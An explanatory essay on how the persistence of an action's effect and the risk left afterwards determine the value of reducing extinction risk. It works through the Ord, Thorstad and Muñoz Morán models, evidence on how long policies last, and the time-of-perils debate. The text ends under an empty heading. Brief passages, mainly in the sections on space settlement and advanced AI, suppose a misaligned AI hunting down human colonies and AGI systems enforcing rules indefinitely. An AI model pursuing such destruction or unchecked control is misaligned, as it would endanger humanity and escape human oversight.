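# How long reductions in existential risk last, and how that determines their value

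## The quantities needed to value a reduction in extinction risk

An existential risk is the risk of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys its potential. Writers on the subject most often mention nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Philosophers, and researchers who advise donors, have tried to estimate how much good it does to lower such a risk, largely to compare this work with other uses of the same money, such as bed nets against malaria. Their models usually count only extinction. A permanent worldwide tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe, but it is harder to model.

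The value of reducing extinction risk depends on how likely extinction was to begin with, how much of that risk the action removes and for how long, and what future humanity has if it survives. For example, a legislature might limit the computing power that AI developers may use, with everyone expecting the next government to repeal the law in five years. If the law works, extinction is a little less likely while it is in force. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán uses a law like this as an example of a short-lived measure and contrasts it with a shield in space that might protect Earth from asteroids for thousands of years.

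### Two durations

Valuing a reduction in extinction risk requires two lengths of time, which are easy to confuse. Persistence (P) is the number of periods for which an action keeps risk lower than it would otherwise have been, which is about five years for the law. The duration of survival is how long humanity lasts after escaping a catastrophe, and it can't be estimated from the law's text or repeal date.

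Suppose the law prevents a disaster in its third year and lapses in its fifth. Humanity might then last another million years, or die in a pandemic four decades later. Persistence is five years either way, but the law extends humanity's survival by far more in the first case. Ord relies on this possibility in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* when he argues that an action aimed at a near-future event can have an expected value proportional to humanity's whole long-term potential. The asteroid shield, by contrast, might work for thousands of years and still extend humanity's survival by only a century, if something other than an asteroid then kills everyone.

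"Persistent" is used to describe both P and the duration of survival. JKM (2023), in *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, worries about interventions that are not persistent enough to keep risk down, which concerns P. JKM then describes extinction as a persistent state and survival as a much less persistent one, which concerns the duration of survival. Someone who confuses the two may conclude that a five-year law cannot matter after its fifth year. The opposite mistake is to think that preventing extinction once secures the future permanently because extinction is permanent.

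### The simple model

The usual starting point is a model that the philosopher Toby Ord presented in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014) as a simple and natural way to value work that reduces existential risk. Sittler developed the model further in *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018), which later writers cite under the name Tom Adamczewski. The philosopher David Thorstad then based a critique, *High risk, low reward*, on the model.

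The model divides time into centuries. Period risk (r) is the chance of extinction in one period, given that humanity has reached it. It should be stated with the length of the period, because a risk of 20% per century is only about 0.22% per year. Cumulative risk is the chance of extinction over a long span. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, gives it as 1 − (1 − r)^N for N centuries. Over ten centuries, cumulative risk is 89% if period risk is 20% per century and 18% if it is 2%.

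The unit of account is the value per period (v), which here is the value of one century of human life at about today's scale. Muñoz Morán works in years, and counts a year like 2023 as roughly 8 billion people with an average of 0.85 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) each, where 1 is a year in full health. A century at that level comes to 680 billion QALYs. Evaluators of health charities mostly use a closely related unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is the loss of one year of healthy life, and rate each charity by the DALYs it averts.

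Now let v and r be the same in every century, and let nothing have value after extinction. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Each century it survives adds v. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

This is 4v if r is 20% per century and 49v if r is 2%. Because every century has the same value, humanity's expected survival time is four centuries in the first case and 49 in the second. Even a low constant risk keeps the expected future fairly short compared with the billions of years some people talk about. Sittler calculates that at 1% per century humanity can expect 99 more centuries, and that the first 69 contribute half of that total.

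Next, someone acts to lower the risk in this century alone. The relative reduction (f) is the fraction by which the action cuts period risk, so that r becomes (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If humanity does survive, it gets the century itself, worth v, and then faces a future exactly like the one it faced at the start, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. The value of the action is the extra chance of survival multiplied by what survival brings:

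fr × v/r = fv.

The risk has cancelled out. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk was high or low:

| | r = 20% per century | r = 2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving this century | 80%, rising to 90% | 98%, rising to 99% |
| Extra chance of survival | 10 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Value if humanity survives the century | 5v | 50v |
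| Value of halving the risk | 0.5v | 0.5v |

The action makes a big difference to a short future when risk is high, and a small difference to a long future when risk is low. Sittler quotes Ord's comment that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes".

An action's estimated value depends heavily on measuring the cut in risk as a fraction. Sittler defends this choice by arguing that a percentage point of risk is much harder to remove when few remain. This assumption is plausible, but Sittler offers no data for it. If the same effort instead removed one percentage point at any level of risk, the action would be worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%. The action's value would then depend on the level of risk, and a higher risk would make it worth less.

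The difference between relative and absolute cuts is also easy to miss when both are given in basis points. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, or 0.0001. Muñoz Morán sets f at one basis point, a relative cut, which would take a risk of 20% to 19.998%. The forum question *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* asks what donors should pay for an absolute cut of one basis point in existential risk, which would take 20% to 19.99%. The absolute cut is five times as large at a starting risk of 20%, and fifty times as large at 2%. Applied to this century's risk, the relative cut is worth 0.0001v, or about three and a half days of life for everyone on Earth.

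### Why the result was a surprise

Many people who want more work on extinction risk believe that the risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, far more so than fighting poverty or disease. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, calls the first belief existential risk pessimism and sets the risk at 20% per century for the sake of argument. The estimates behind this belief measure different outcomes. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, the astronomer Martin Rees gave even odds of civilisation collapsing by then, and participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave a median of 19% for human extinction.

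In the simple model, the first belief does not support the second, though it may seem to because people generally do more about likely threats than unlikely ones. The model also limits the value of reducing this century's risk. Since f cannot exceed 1, even eliminating the risk is worth only v. Thorstad gives the example of an action that cuts the risk by one trillionth. With a population of 8 billion, the expected gain is about 0.8 of a life-year, and lifting a few people out of poverty might well do more good.

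The astronomical figures come from a different calculation, which multiplies the value of a vast future by a small change in the chance of reaching it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, which is 10^16 lives of a hundred years each, and concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad objects that the risk in this calculation has to be cumulative risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even one chance in a hundred million of lasting that long, period risk must stay below about two in a million per century. Someone who expects a 20% risk in this century and every later one cannot use the figure of 10^16 lives, because at that level of risk humanity's expected future is five centuries.

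I would be wrong to read fv as a small number, though.

A 1% cut in this century's risk is worth a year of life for everyone alive, which would be good value at most prices. Ord's 2014 abstract describes the value in the model as "large, but not overwhelming", and Thorstad grants in *High risk, low reward* that reducing risk could be quite valuable. Whether it is a better use of money than a good health charity depends on how much the cut costs.

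### The assumptions behind fv

Muñoz Morán lists six assumptions in the simple model:

- Every century has the same value. Thorstad, replying to readers of the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, recalled having called this one "bonkers", since later centuries may hold more people living better lives.
- Every century has the same risk.
- Nothing has value after extinction.
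- The action removes a fraction of the risk.
- The action lowers risk in this century only.
- A century is the shortest unit of time.

Muñoz Morán keeps the third and fourth assumptions and relaxes the rest. The last two rule out the five-year law, because the model cannot represent an effect that ends partway through a century.

The assumption of constant risk lowers the value of reducing risk more than any other assumption. The main alternative is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. Post-peril risk is the period risk that remains after that fall. Suppose risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century then brings 1,000v, compared with 5v if risk stays at 20%, and halving this century's risk is worth 100v instead of 0.5v. Thorstad doubts that such a fall is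 coming, and much of the dispute is about this question because the value of reducing risk depends so heavily on the answer.

Background risk is the extinction risk that an action leaves untouched, whether from other causes or in later periods. The f in fv is the fraction of total risk that an action removes, and most actions address only one cause. Suppose AI accounts for one percentage point of risk this century and a measure halves it. If total risk is 20%, the measure removes a fortieth of it and is worth two and a half years of human life, but if total risk is 2%, it removes a quarter and is worth twenty-five years. The level of risk therefore cancels out only for an action that cuts all risks in the same proportion. Other dangers lower the value of an action against a single danger, a point that Thorstad makes against published estimates for biosecurity.

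### The CURVE sequence

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises on how to do the most good with limited money, took up these questions in CURVE ("Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation"), a series of reports from October and November 2023. In *Causes and uncertainty*, Bob Fischer and Hayley Clatterbuck explain that the series aims to examine two common claims. The first is that donors should choose whatever has the highest expected value, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The second is that this rule favours work on existential risk over everything else.

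Some of the reports concern the first claim and examine moral theories and attitudes to risk that depart from expected value. Two other pieces bear directly on the value of a five-year law. The Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model is a software tool that lets users enter their own assumptions and compare, say, work on AI safety with cash transfers to poor households. Muñoz Morán's report, summarised in Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, extends the simple model. Ord had assumed that a reduction in risk lasts one century, and Thorstad had added only a brief treatment of permanent effects. Muñoz Morán measures time in years and lets persistence, P, be any whole number of years, so the five-year law can be modelled with P = 5.

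## Choosing how long the reduction lasts

Unlike the five-year law, most actions have no expected end date, so anyone estimating their value must choose P and decide how the effect changes over time. Muñoz Morán uses the simplest pattern, in which the action cuts risk by the same fraction in each of the first P periods and has no effect afterwards. In his example, the risks in the first four periods are 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. An action that halves risk with P = 3 changes them to 0.25, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.4, which raises humanity's chance of surviving all four periods from 12% to about 30%.

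His fuller example works in years. Extinction risk is 0.2229% per year for the first century, which gives a one in five chance of extinction by the end of it. (His main text gives one in five as the chance of surviving, but a footnote has the correct figure.) The risk then falls to 0.01% per year until the universe ends at year 10,000. Without action to reduce the risk, humanity's expected future is about 5,117 years.

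Halving the risk for the first five years raises the chance of surviving them from 98.89% to 99.44%. If humanity survives those years, it can expect about 5,170 more, so the extra 0.554 percentage points are worth about 28.6 years of a world like today's. If the risk stayed at 0.2229% per year forever, the same cut would be worth only about 2.5 years, entirely because humanity could expect fewer years after the first five.

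### The value of persistence when risk is constant

Let v now stand for the value of one year, and let risk and value stay constant. A cut in the first year alone is worth fv, as in the simple model. A cut in the second year is also worth fv to people who reach that year, but humanity reaches it only with probability 1 − r, so today it is worth fv(1 − r). The third year's cut is worth fv(1 − r)², and so on. Over P years the total is

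fv + fv(1 − r) + … + fv(1 − r)^(P − 1) = fv(1 − (1 − r)^P)/r.

This leaves out one effect, which is that the earlier cuts make humanity slightly more likely to reach the later ones. For small f it hardly matters. With r at 0.2229% per year and f at 0.01%, the formula matches the figures in Muñoz Morán's results almost exactly:

| Persistence | Formula (years of today's world) | Muñoz Morán's figure | Equivalent for everyone alive |
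|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.000100 | 0.0000999 | 53 minutes |
| 5 years | 0.000498 | 0.000498 | 4.4 hours |
| 50 years | 0.00474 | 0.00474 | 1.7 days |
| 500 years | 0.0302 | 0.0302 | 11 days |
| 2,000 years | 0.0443 | 0.0443 | 16 days |

The value levels off at fv/r, which here is 0.0449 years. A cut that lasts 2,000 years has about 99% of that value, because at this level of risk humanity has about a 1% chance of surviving that long.

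In her 2024 conference talk *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck called persistence an extremely strong driver of these estimates. She contrasted a measure that Congress overturns after five years with one that lowers risk for a century or more. At constant risk, a reduction that lasts a century is worth 18 times as much as one that lasts five years. Muñoz Morán adds that returns diminish, so extending a one-year reduction by a year is much more valuable than extending a hundred-year one by a year. That overstates the difference at the level of risk he assumes, where the 101st year of a reduction is worth about 80% as much as the second.

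Returns diminish much faster when risk is high. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers an action that cuts risk by the fraction f in this century and every later one. The future was worth v/r − v before the action, with v once more the value of a century, and is worth v/((1 − f)r) − v after it. The gain is therefore

(f/(1 − f)) × (v/r).

At a risk of 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century. The same cut for one century is worth a tenth of a century, so making it permanent multiplies its value by less than six. At a risk of 0.1% per century, permanence would multiply the value by more than a thousand. High background risk limits the value of making a cut permanent. In the 20% case, an 18% risk remains in every century after the cut, so humanity will probably not last long enough to enjoy most of the later benefits.

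The cap is higher for very large cuts. A permanent 90% cut when risk is 20% adds 45 centuries of value, since it leaves a risk of only 2%. But removing all risk for only the next N centuries adds just N centuries of value.

### When the danger passes, or returns

Under a time of perils, the risk itself falls after a while, whatever the action does. Muñoz Morán also models a future with two dangerous eras, which he calls great filters. In his illustration, 500 quiet years separate two dangerous centuries. For the same 0.01% cut, and with every year worth the same, he finds:

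| Persistence | Time of perils (years of today's world) | Two dangerous eras |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.00177 | 0.00146 |
| 50 years | 0.0884 | 0.0725 |
| 500 years | 0.207 | 0.170 |
| 2,000 years | 0.312 | 0.382 |

In the time of perils column, value grows almost in proportion to persistence up to 50 years. Another tenfold increase in persistence, to 500 years, little more than doubles the value. With the risks from the 28.6-year example and a universe that never ends, the first hundred years, while the peril lasts, account for about 85% of the value of a 500-year cut. After that, the action removes 0.01% of an already small risk.

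The second dangerous era makes it important again for reductions to last very long. A 500-year reduction expires before that era begins, while a 2,000-year reduction covers it, so going from 500 to 2,000 years multiplies the value by 2.2 instead of 1.5. An asteroid shield would gain little from this unless asteroids were part of the second danger. The model assumes that the action removes the same fraction of total risk in both eras, which is a strong assumption for a measure designed against today's technologies.

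Rethink Priorities concluded that a reduction in risk must persist for a relatively long time to have great value, and that such persistence could be implausible. These figures only partly support that conclusion, because a reduction that lasts 25 years during a time of perils is worth as much as one that lasts 2,000 years under constant risk.

### A sharp end or a gradual decay

A law might stop working on the day of its repeal, but an institution or a norm more often weakens over time. New dangers that it does not address may also come to make up a larger share of total risk. A simple way to model this is to let the effect shrink by a constant proportion each period. If a share d of the effect carries over from one period to the next, and risk and value are constant, a small cut is worth

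fv/(1 − d(1 − r)).

When d is 1, the effect does not decay and the result is again fv/r. If the action instead keeps 99% of its effect from each century to the next, it is worth 83% less than a permanent cut when risk is 0.2% per century, and 97% less when risk is 0.03%. At 20% per century the loss is only about 4%, because humanity is unlikely to last long enough for the decay to matter. Decay therefore most reduces the estimates that looked best, which combine a low risk with an effect that lasts for thousands of centuries.

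Over shorter spans, the choice of how the reduction fades matters less than the choice of how long it lasts. At 0.2229% per year, a reduction that halves every 50 years is worth as much as one that stays constant for 67 years and then stops. Someone who can only say that an effect will fade over several decades can model it as ending abruptly without much error, provided they set P somewhat longer than the half-life.

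### Whether someone else would have acted

If a foundation pays for a safety measure that a government was about to adopt anyway, the measure may last for decades while P is only a year or two, because P includes only the foundation's contribution. Muñoz Morán raises this problem in a footnote, giving the example of an action that lowers risk for ten years from year 1 but that someone else would otherwise have taken in year 5. He leaves the answer to future work and refers to a framework for attributing long-term effects.

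That framework comes from *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022), which splits the value an action adds by bringing about or prolonging a state of affairs into three factors. Persistence is the total time the state lasts, given the action. Contingency is the fraction of that time that depends on the action. Significance is the average value per period of the extra time. In the paper's example, a state contributes 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. It would have existed in the second and third periods anyway, so the action adds only the first and fourth. Persistence is 4 periods, contingency is one half, and significance is 4.5 units per period. Their product is 9 units, the value of the two added periods.

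If the state of affairs is a lower level of risk, P is their persistence multiplied by their contingency. Muñoz Morán's puzzle then has several answers, depending on what the other actor does:

- The other measure would also have ended after year 10. Protection lasts ten years, and four of them depend on the first action, so contingency is 0.4 and P is 4.
- The other actor waits until the first measure lapses, then provides ten more years. Protection now lasts twenty years instead of ten, so P is 10.
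- The other actor would have covered years 5 to 14, but now never acts. Protection lasts ten years either way, and the first action has only moved it forward.

In the last case contingency is zero, and calculating significance would require dividing by zero. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that their factors make most intuitive sense when an action mainly lengthens a state. The risk model can still be used here. If risk is a constant 0.2229% per year, moving the protection forward is worth about 2% of what four extra years of protection would be worth. It would be worth far more if the danger were greatest in the first four years.

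Usually nobody knows whether the other actor would have stepped in, so MacAskill and colleagues use expected durations. If there was an even chance that nobody else would have acted, and the first case applies otherwise, the expected P is seven years.

### How long safety measures last

Muñoz Morán suggests that persistence is unlikely to exceed 50 years, because political and technological changes weaken an action's effects and someone else will probably achieve something similar eventually. He also thinks that actions rarely reduce risk both by a lot and for a long time. He offers this as a hypothesis, without data. This last reason also doesn't really limit persistence, since it allows small effects that last for centuries.

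The best evidence on political durability suggests longer effects. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *How long do policy changes matter?*, collected more than 800 state policies that American voters narrowly passed or rejected in referendums since 1900. Votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold are close to a natural experiment, because the policies on either side should otherwise be similar. A hundred years later, just under 80% of the narrowly passed policies were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrowly rejected ones. The comparison accounts for both repeal and later adoption, so the gap of about 40 points measures the effect of passing a policy.

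Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of this effect at about 50 years, with a much slower decline after the first few decades. Analysts often assume about five years, which he thinks is too low by more than a factor of ten. With a constant extinction risk of 0.2229% per year, a law that cut that risk would be worth about seven times as much as the same law with P = 5, even if the gap were only 40 points for the whole century and zero afterwards. One reader objected that analysts may choose a short period to allow for other weaknesses in a policy. Freitas-Groff accepted that the yearly benefit and the length of the period are not independent, but still favoured 50 to 100 years for most issues. Analysts who raise P to 100 should therefore check that f is realistic for the later decades too.

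A limit on AI computing power might not last as long as a typical referendum policy. Freitas-Groff found that policies persisted less when news coverage before the vote was heavier, and he found some sign that failed policies return in a weaker form when their terms are negotiable. Both conditions are likely to apply to AI. A computing limit could also stay in force long after better algorithms had made it useless, and it would still count as a success in his data.

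International agreements have a mixed record of lasting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which had no end date but which the United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations. The 1947 trade agreement GATT also ended, but its 1994 successor incorporated its rules. Measuring persistence by GATT's 47 years as a document would therefore understate how long its rules lasted.

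Recent proposals for AI agreements cover much shorter periods. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends one that ends after five years, with limits that can be relaxed under conditions concerning preparedness for rogue AI and catastrophic misuse. Even five years may be hard to achieve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models rival countries that pause frontier AI while computing power continues to grow. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time the other side has to respond. In the model, verified safety research on both sides extends cooperation to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These simulated results are sensitive to the assumed costs and growth rates, but they give a reason other than elections for a short P.

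An agreement's effect can outlast the agreement. If countries use a five-year pause to make AI safer, risk stays lower afterwards and P is more than five. If they only postpone the danger, risk may rise above its old path when the pause ends. For example, if a pause halves a constant annual risk of 0.2229% for five years, then raises it to 50% above its original level for the next five, the two effects almost cancel. The pause's value falls from 2.5 years, counting only the first five years, to about nine days.

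The argument for much longer persistence depends on future technology. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that past institutions decayed because their founders died and could not control their successors. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could remove that limit. A government could build an AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution, give it the power to do so and store copies of it in many places. The government could then reload the original to check whether later versions had drifted from that goal. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify the other's systems. The essay describes such arrangements as reasonably likely and notes that a dictator could use the same methods.

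Thorstad finds it plausible that institutions founded today could reduce risk for several centuries, but not that they or their descendants will still be doing so in millions of years. Forethought argues directly against the second judgment, but gives less reason to think that a particular grant or law today would reduce risk for that long. In *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a forum discussion of Muñoz Morán's report, a reader called Arepo named benign AI and settlement of other planets as two changes that could cut risk greatly for a very long time. Muñoz Morán agreed about their potential but thought any single intervention unlikely to make much progress towards them.

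His reply suggests treating such an intervention as a small change in the chance of reaching a safer era. The post-peril risk then already includes the safety of that era, so an estimate that also gives the intervention a P of thousands of years would count the same benefit twice.

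## Choosing the risk that remains afterwards

The risk that remains once present dangers have passed can change an estimate even more than persistence does. In the simple model, no cut in this century's risk can be worth more than v, the value of one century. That limit could be higher if later centuries were worth far more than this one or were far safer. *High risk, low reward* examines both assumptions using an action that cuts this century's risk by 10%, which is worth 0.1v without either assumption.

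### Growth in value while risk stays high

Suppose the second century from now is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. The value of the cut then rises from fv to fv/r, which is 0.5v. If value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century is worth 100v, the cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r², or 4.5v. Even if value grows with the cube of time, as it might if settlers spread through space in every direction at a steady speed, the cut is worth only 60.5v.

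These gains are small because humanity probably won't survive to see most of the growth. Under quadratic growth the hundredth century would be worth 10,000v, but the chance of reaching it is about one in five billion. At a risk of 0.2% per century, the same growth makes the cut worth 49,950v. Growth in value therefore raises the value of the cut most for people who already think that risk is low.

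If value instead grows exponentially, by 25% per century (about 0.22% per year), the growth fully offsets a 20% risk per century and the expected value of the future becomes infinite. Thorstad replies that such growth cannot go on indefinitely. Average income growing at 2.1% per year would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries, and someone a million times richer is not a million times better off.

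That is a good reply to endless growth, but not to a rapid rise that levels off at a very high ceiling. Muñoz Morán models such a rise as logistic growth. A 0.01% cut in risk lasting five years is then worth 180 years of today's world, even if risk never otherwise falls, compared with 4.4 hours if value is constant. This requires the average future year to be worth about 360,000 times as much as a year today. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, similarly suggests, without a model, that a civilisation lasting only 10,000 years might create huge numbers of happy digital minds. So Thorstad's result holds if value grows slowly over many centuries. Someone who expects value to soar within the next few centuries can reject the result, but has to defend that forecast. Thorstad notes that the best demographic models project a shrinking population.

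### How a time of perils raises the value

The other assumption is that risk falls. In Thorstad's model of the time of perils, an action that cuts this century's risk is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N − 1) f V_SAFE.

N is the number of perilous centuries, including this one, and r is the risk in each of them. V_SAFE is the value of the future after the peril ends. If post-peril risk is r_l per century, V_SAFE is v(1 − r_l)/r_l.

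The first term is the benefit during the peril and never exceeds fv. Almost all the value in the favourable cases comes from the second. Take two perilous centuries at 20%, followed by a risk of 0.1% per century. The 10% cut raises the chance of surviving this century by two percentage points. Humanity must then get through the other perilous century, which has a probability of 80%, to reach a future worth 999v. Multiplying 0.02, 0.8 and 999v gives almost exactly 16v. (The text of the paper puts this case at 160 centuries, but its formula and table both give 16.)

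Thorstad's table shows how quickly the value of the same 10% cut collapses:

| Post-peril risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

Each extra century of peril reduces the second term by a fifth, so it halves about every three centuries. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% daily chance of death for one weekend with a person who faces it every day for a year. The first should spend a lot on surviving the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might do better to enjoy the time left.

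Pessimism about this century also strengthens the case for reducing risk if the danger will soon be over, but weakens it if the danger will last. With two perilous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, the 10% cut is worth about eight times as much when present risk is 20% as when it is 2%. With twenty perilous centuries, the cut is worth less than a third as much at 20% as at 2%.

### Growth once risk has fallen

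Growth and safety multiply each other's effects. Muñoz Morán's results for a 0.01% cut lasting five years, in years of today's world, are:

| Growth in value | Constant risk | Time of perils | Time of perils ÷ constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000498 | 0.00887 | 18 |
| Linear | 0.00274 | 0.911 | 332 |
| Quadratic | 0.0250 | 182 | 7,280 |
| Cubic | 0.337 | 54,600 | 162,000 |
| Logistic | 180 | 8,620 | 48 |

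In the time of perils column, the cut in risk is about 6.2 million times as valuable under cubic growth as under constant value. Muñoz Morán gives 11 million in his text, which his table does not support. He also writes that a second dangerous era reduces the value by about a quarter, but the reduction in the table is about 19%.

His time of perils figures imply a post-peril risk of about 1% per century. Thorstad found it hard to see how any further change to the model could produce a very high value at this level of risk, but growth in value can. If value grows quadratically throughout, Thorstad's case of two perilous centuries and a 1% post-peril risk gives about 32,000v instead of 1.6v. This requires value to keep growing for hundreds of centuries, so the very high estimates depend on forecasts of both growth and safety.

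### Wisdom and wealth

People who think present risk is high usually attribute it to new technology. Thorstad points out that later technology will probably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects risk to fall needs a further argument.

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that humanity's power had outgrown its wisdom, and that people would be relatively safe once their wisdom caught up. Ord likens humanity to a child who will grow up by acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce risk so much. He takes unity as a test case. A government that represents 5% of the world's people would have twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction if it came to act for everyone. China and India, with more than 15% each, would have less than seven times as much. Even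 if risk fell twentyfold, it would only drop from 20% to 1%, which is still far too high in a model without growth.

This calculation includes only the effect of the stronger motive. A united world would also have no rival states to fight wars or race to build weapons, so risk could fall by more than twentyfold. That makes unity more desirable but gives no reason to expect it. Thorstad similarly objects that voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

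The economic argument has a clearer mechanism. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 growth model, society produces consumption goods (C) and safety (H), and risk is proportional to C^ε H^(−β), where ε and β are positive constants. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a society that allocates resources optimally moves workers and researchers into safety. Under certain conditions, risk rises and then falls exponentially towards zero. Economists call a similar pattern in pollution a Kuznets curve.

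Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but raises three objections:

- Most pessimists worry about AI and engineered diseases, whose danger comes from technology and not from how much people consume.
- Safety technology can be dangerous too. A system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it.
- Real societies do not allocate resources optimally. Safety benefits every country, so each would prefer the others to pay for it.

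In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) answer the first objection by treating technology as the source of the risk. They find that faster development typically still lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because humanity spends less time at each level of technology and sooner becomes rich enough to sacrifice more for safety. In a later version (2025), they add that development also speeds up technical solutions, and conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is usually above zero.

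Their Kuznets curve still comes from optimal policy, so the third objection applies here too. Timing is also a problem because, as Thorstad notes, risk in Aschenbrenner's original model may rise for several centuries before it falls. If the perilous period lasted ten centuries instead of two, the value in the 16v case would fall to 2.8v.

### Settling other planets

People on one planet might survive a disaster on another. Thorstad accepts this for natural disasters, but Ord estimates natural existential risk this century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI able to control all life on Earth. Settlements many light years apart might have years to prepare for a threat, but they probably won't exist for millennia.

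In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) argues that if there were enough space settlements, humanity could have a long future even if only a minority survived. Distance makes war difficult and often pointless, and some groups would leave Earth to avoid its dangers. They might cut off all communication, which would protect them from hostile software or ideas.

In the comments, a reader called titotal replied that a hostile AI could send an automated probe. Spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, and colonies there would be more fragile than Earth. Rendall thought an AI was unlikely to want to destroy isolated settlements and that distance would favour the defenders. But as titotal noted, doubts about motive apply equally to remote islanders on Earth. An AI that would leave them alone is less of an extinction risk to begin with, while one that wants every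 available resource would target colonies too.

How much the settlements reduce extinction risk depends on how many dangers they share. If ten of them each faced an independent 20% risk of destruction per century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about one in ten million. If one percentage point of that risk came from dangers that would destroy them all at once, extinction risk could not fall below 1% per century. Another commenter, JordanStone, argued that more settlements could raise the shared risk, since any of them might invent something able to destroy the rest.

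### Advanced AI

Thorstad does not examine the argument that matters most to many people who work on AI, which is that AI might end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every risk. He acknowledges this possibility in a footnote but considers the question too large for the paper.

In a 2022 forum comment, the researcher Carl Shulman gave seven reasons to expect existential risk to approach zero within a few centuries. Several do not depend on AI. For example, cheap detection and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases, and local production could recover quickly from disruption. But much of his argument does depend on AI. Aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the goals people intend, would block misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman thinks humanity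 has a better than even chance of reaching a state of near-zero risk.

He was replying to *The discount rate is not zero*, a forum essay which argues that old threats persist, new ones keep appearing and dangerous technology becomes easier to obtain. It estimates humanity's expected future at only 8,200 years. In the discussion below the essay, one reader doubted that aligned AI could fend off its rivals so consistently, and suggested that extinction risk from this cause alone might be 1–5% per century. Others answered that a rogue AI would be vastly outnumbered and would have no spare resources to grow with. One put the remaining risk at about one in a million per century. None of these estimates is based on data, and the value they imply for a safe future ranges from 19 to 99 centuries at the first reader's figures to about a million centuries at the last.

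AI could also make the period of peril short. In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a follow-up to his piece on space, Rendall separates dangers that recur each year, such as nuclear war, from the arrival of superintelligent AI, which humanity might have to survive only once. If most present risk is of the second kind, N is small. Rendall grants that some risk would remain unless a benign AI gained a permanent advantage over its competitors. He puts the chance that something secures humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%, which he calls a subjective judgement.

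*Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023), a report for Rethink Priorities, breaks the AI version of the argument into 18 premises. They concern high risk now, aligned AI's ability to reduce risk and keep it low, the value of the resulting future, and the moral theory that makes this future so important. Bernard gives no probability for each premise but thinks a low credence in the whole argument is reasonable, and warns that relying on it alone means basing decisions on probabilities below 1%. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each were 75% likely, the whole argument would be about 0.6% likely.

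That calculation is too harsh to use for choosing the risk that remains after the period of peril. Bernard accepts that some of the premises may be unnecessary, and the premises are unlikely to be independent. Anyone who starts from a 20% risk this century has already accepted several of them. Others concern ethics or the quality of the future and should be accounted for elsewhere in the estimate.

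The dispute revived in December 2025, when Bentham's Bulldog argued that advanced AI has a non-trivial chance of practically eliminating extinction risk for billions of years. A commenter, mhendric, replied that this changes the case for reducing risk, because donors would now have to believe that a dangerous technology can also remove every other danger, which many would find unattractive. Thorstad answered Bentham's Bulldog and others later that month in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He listed what the high estimates require: risk of perhaps 10–20% this century, a fall of four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then risk that stays that low without exception for a million years or more. He asked for direct arguments for these claims. Forethought's argument that AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely is one attempt to support the last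 claim, though it does not show that anyone will build such a system or design it to prevent extinction.

### Averaging over scenarios

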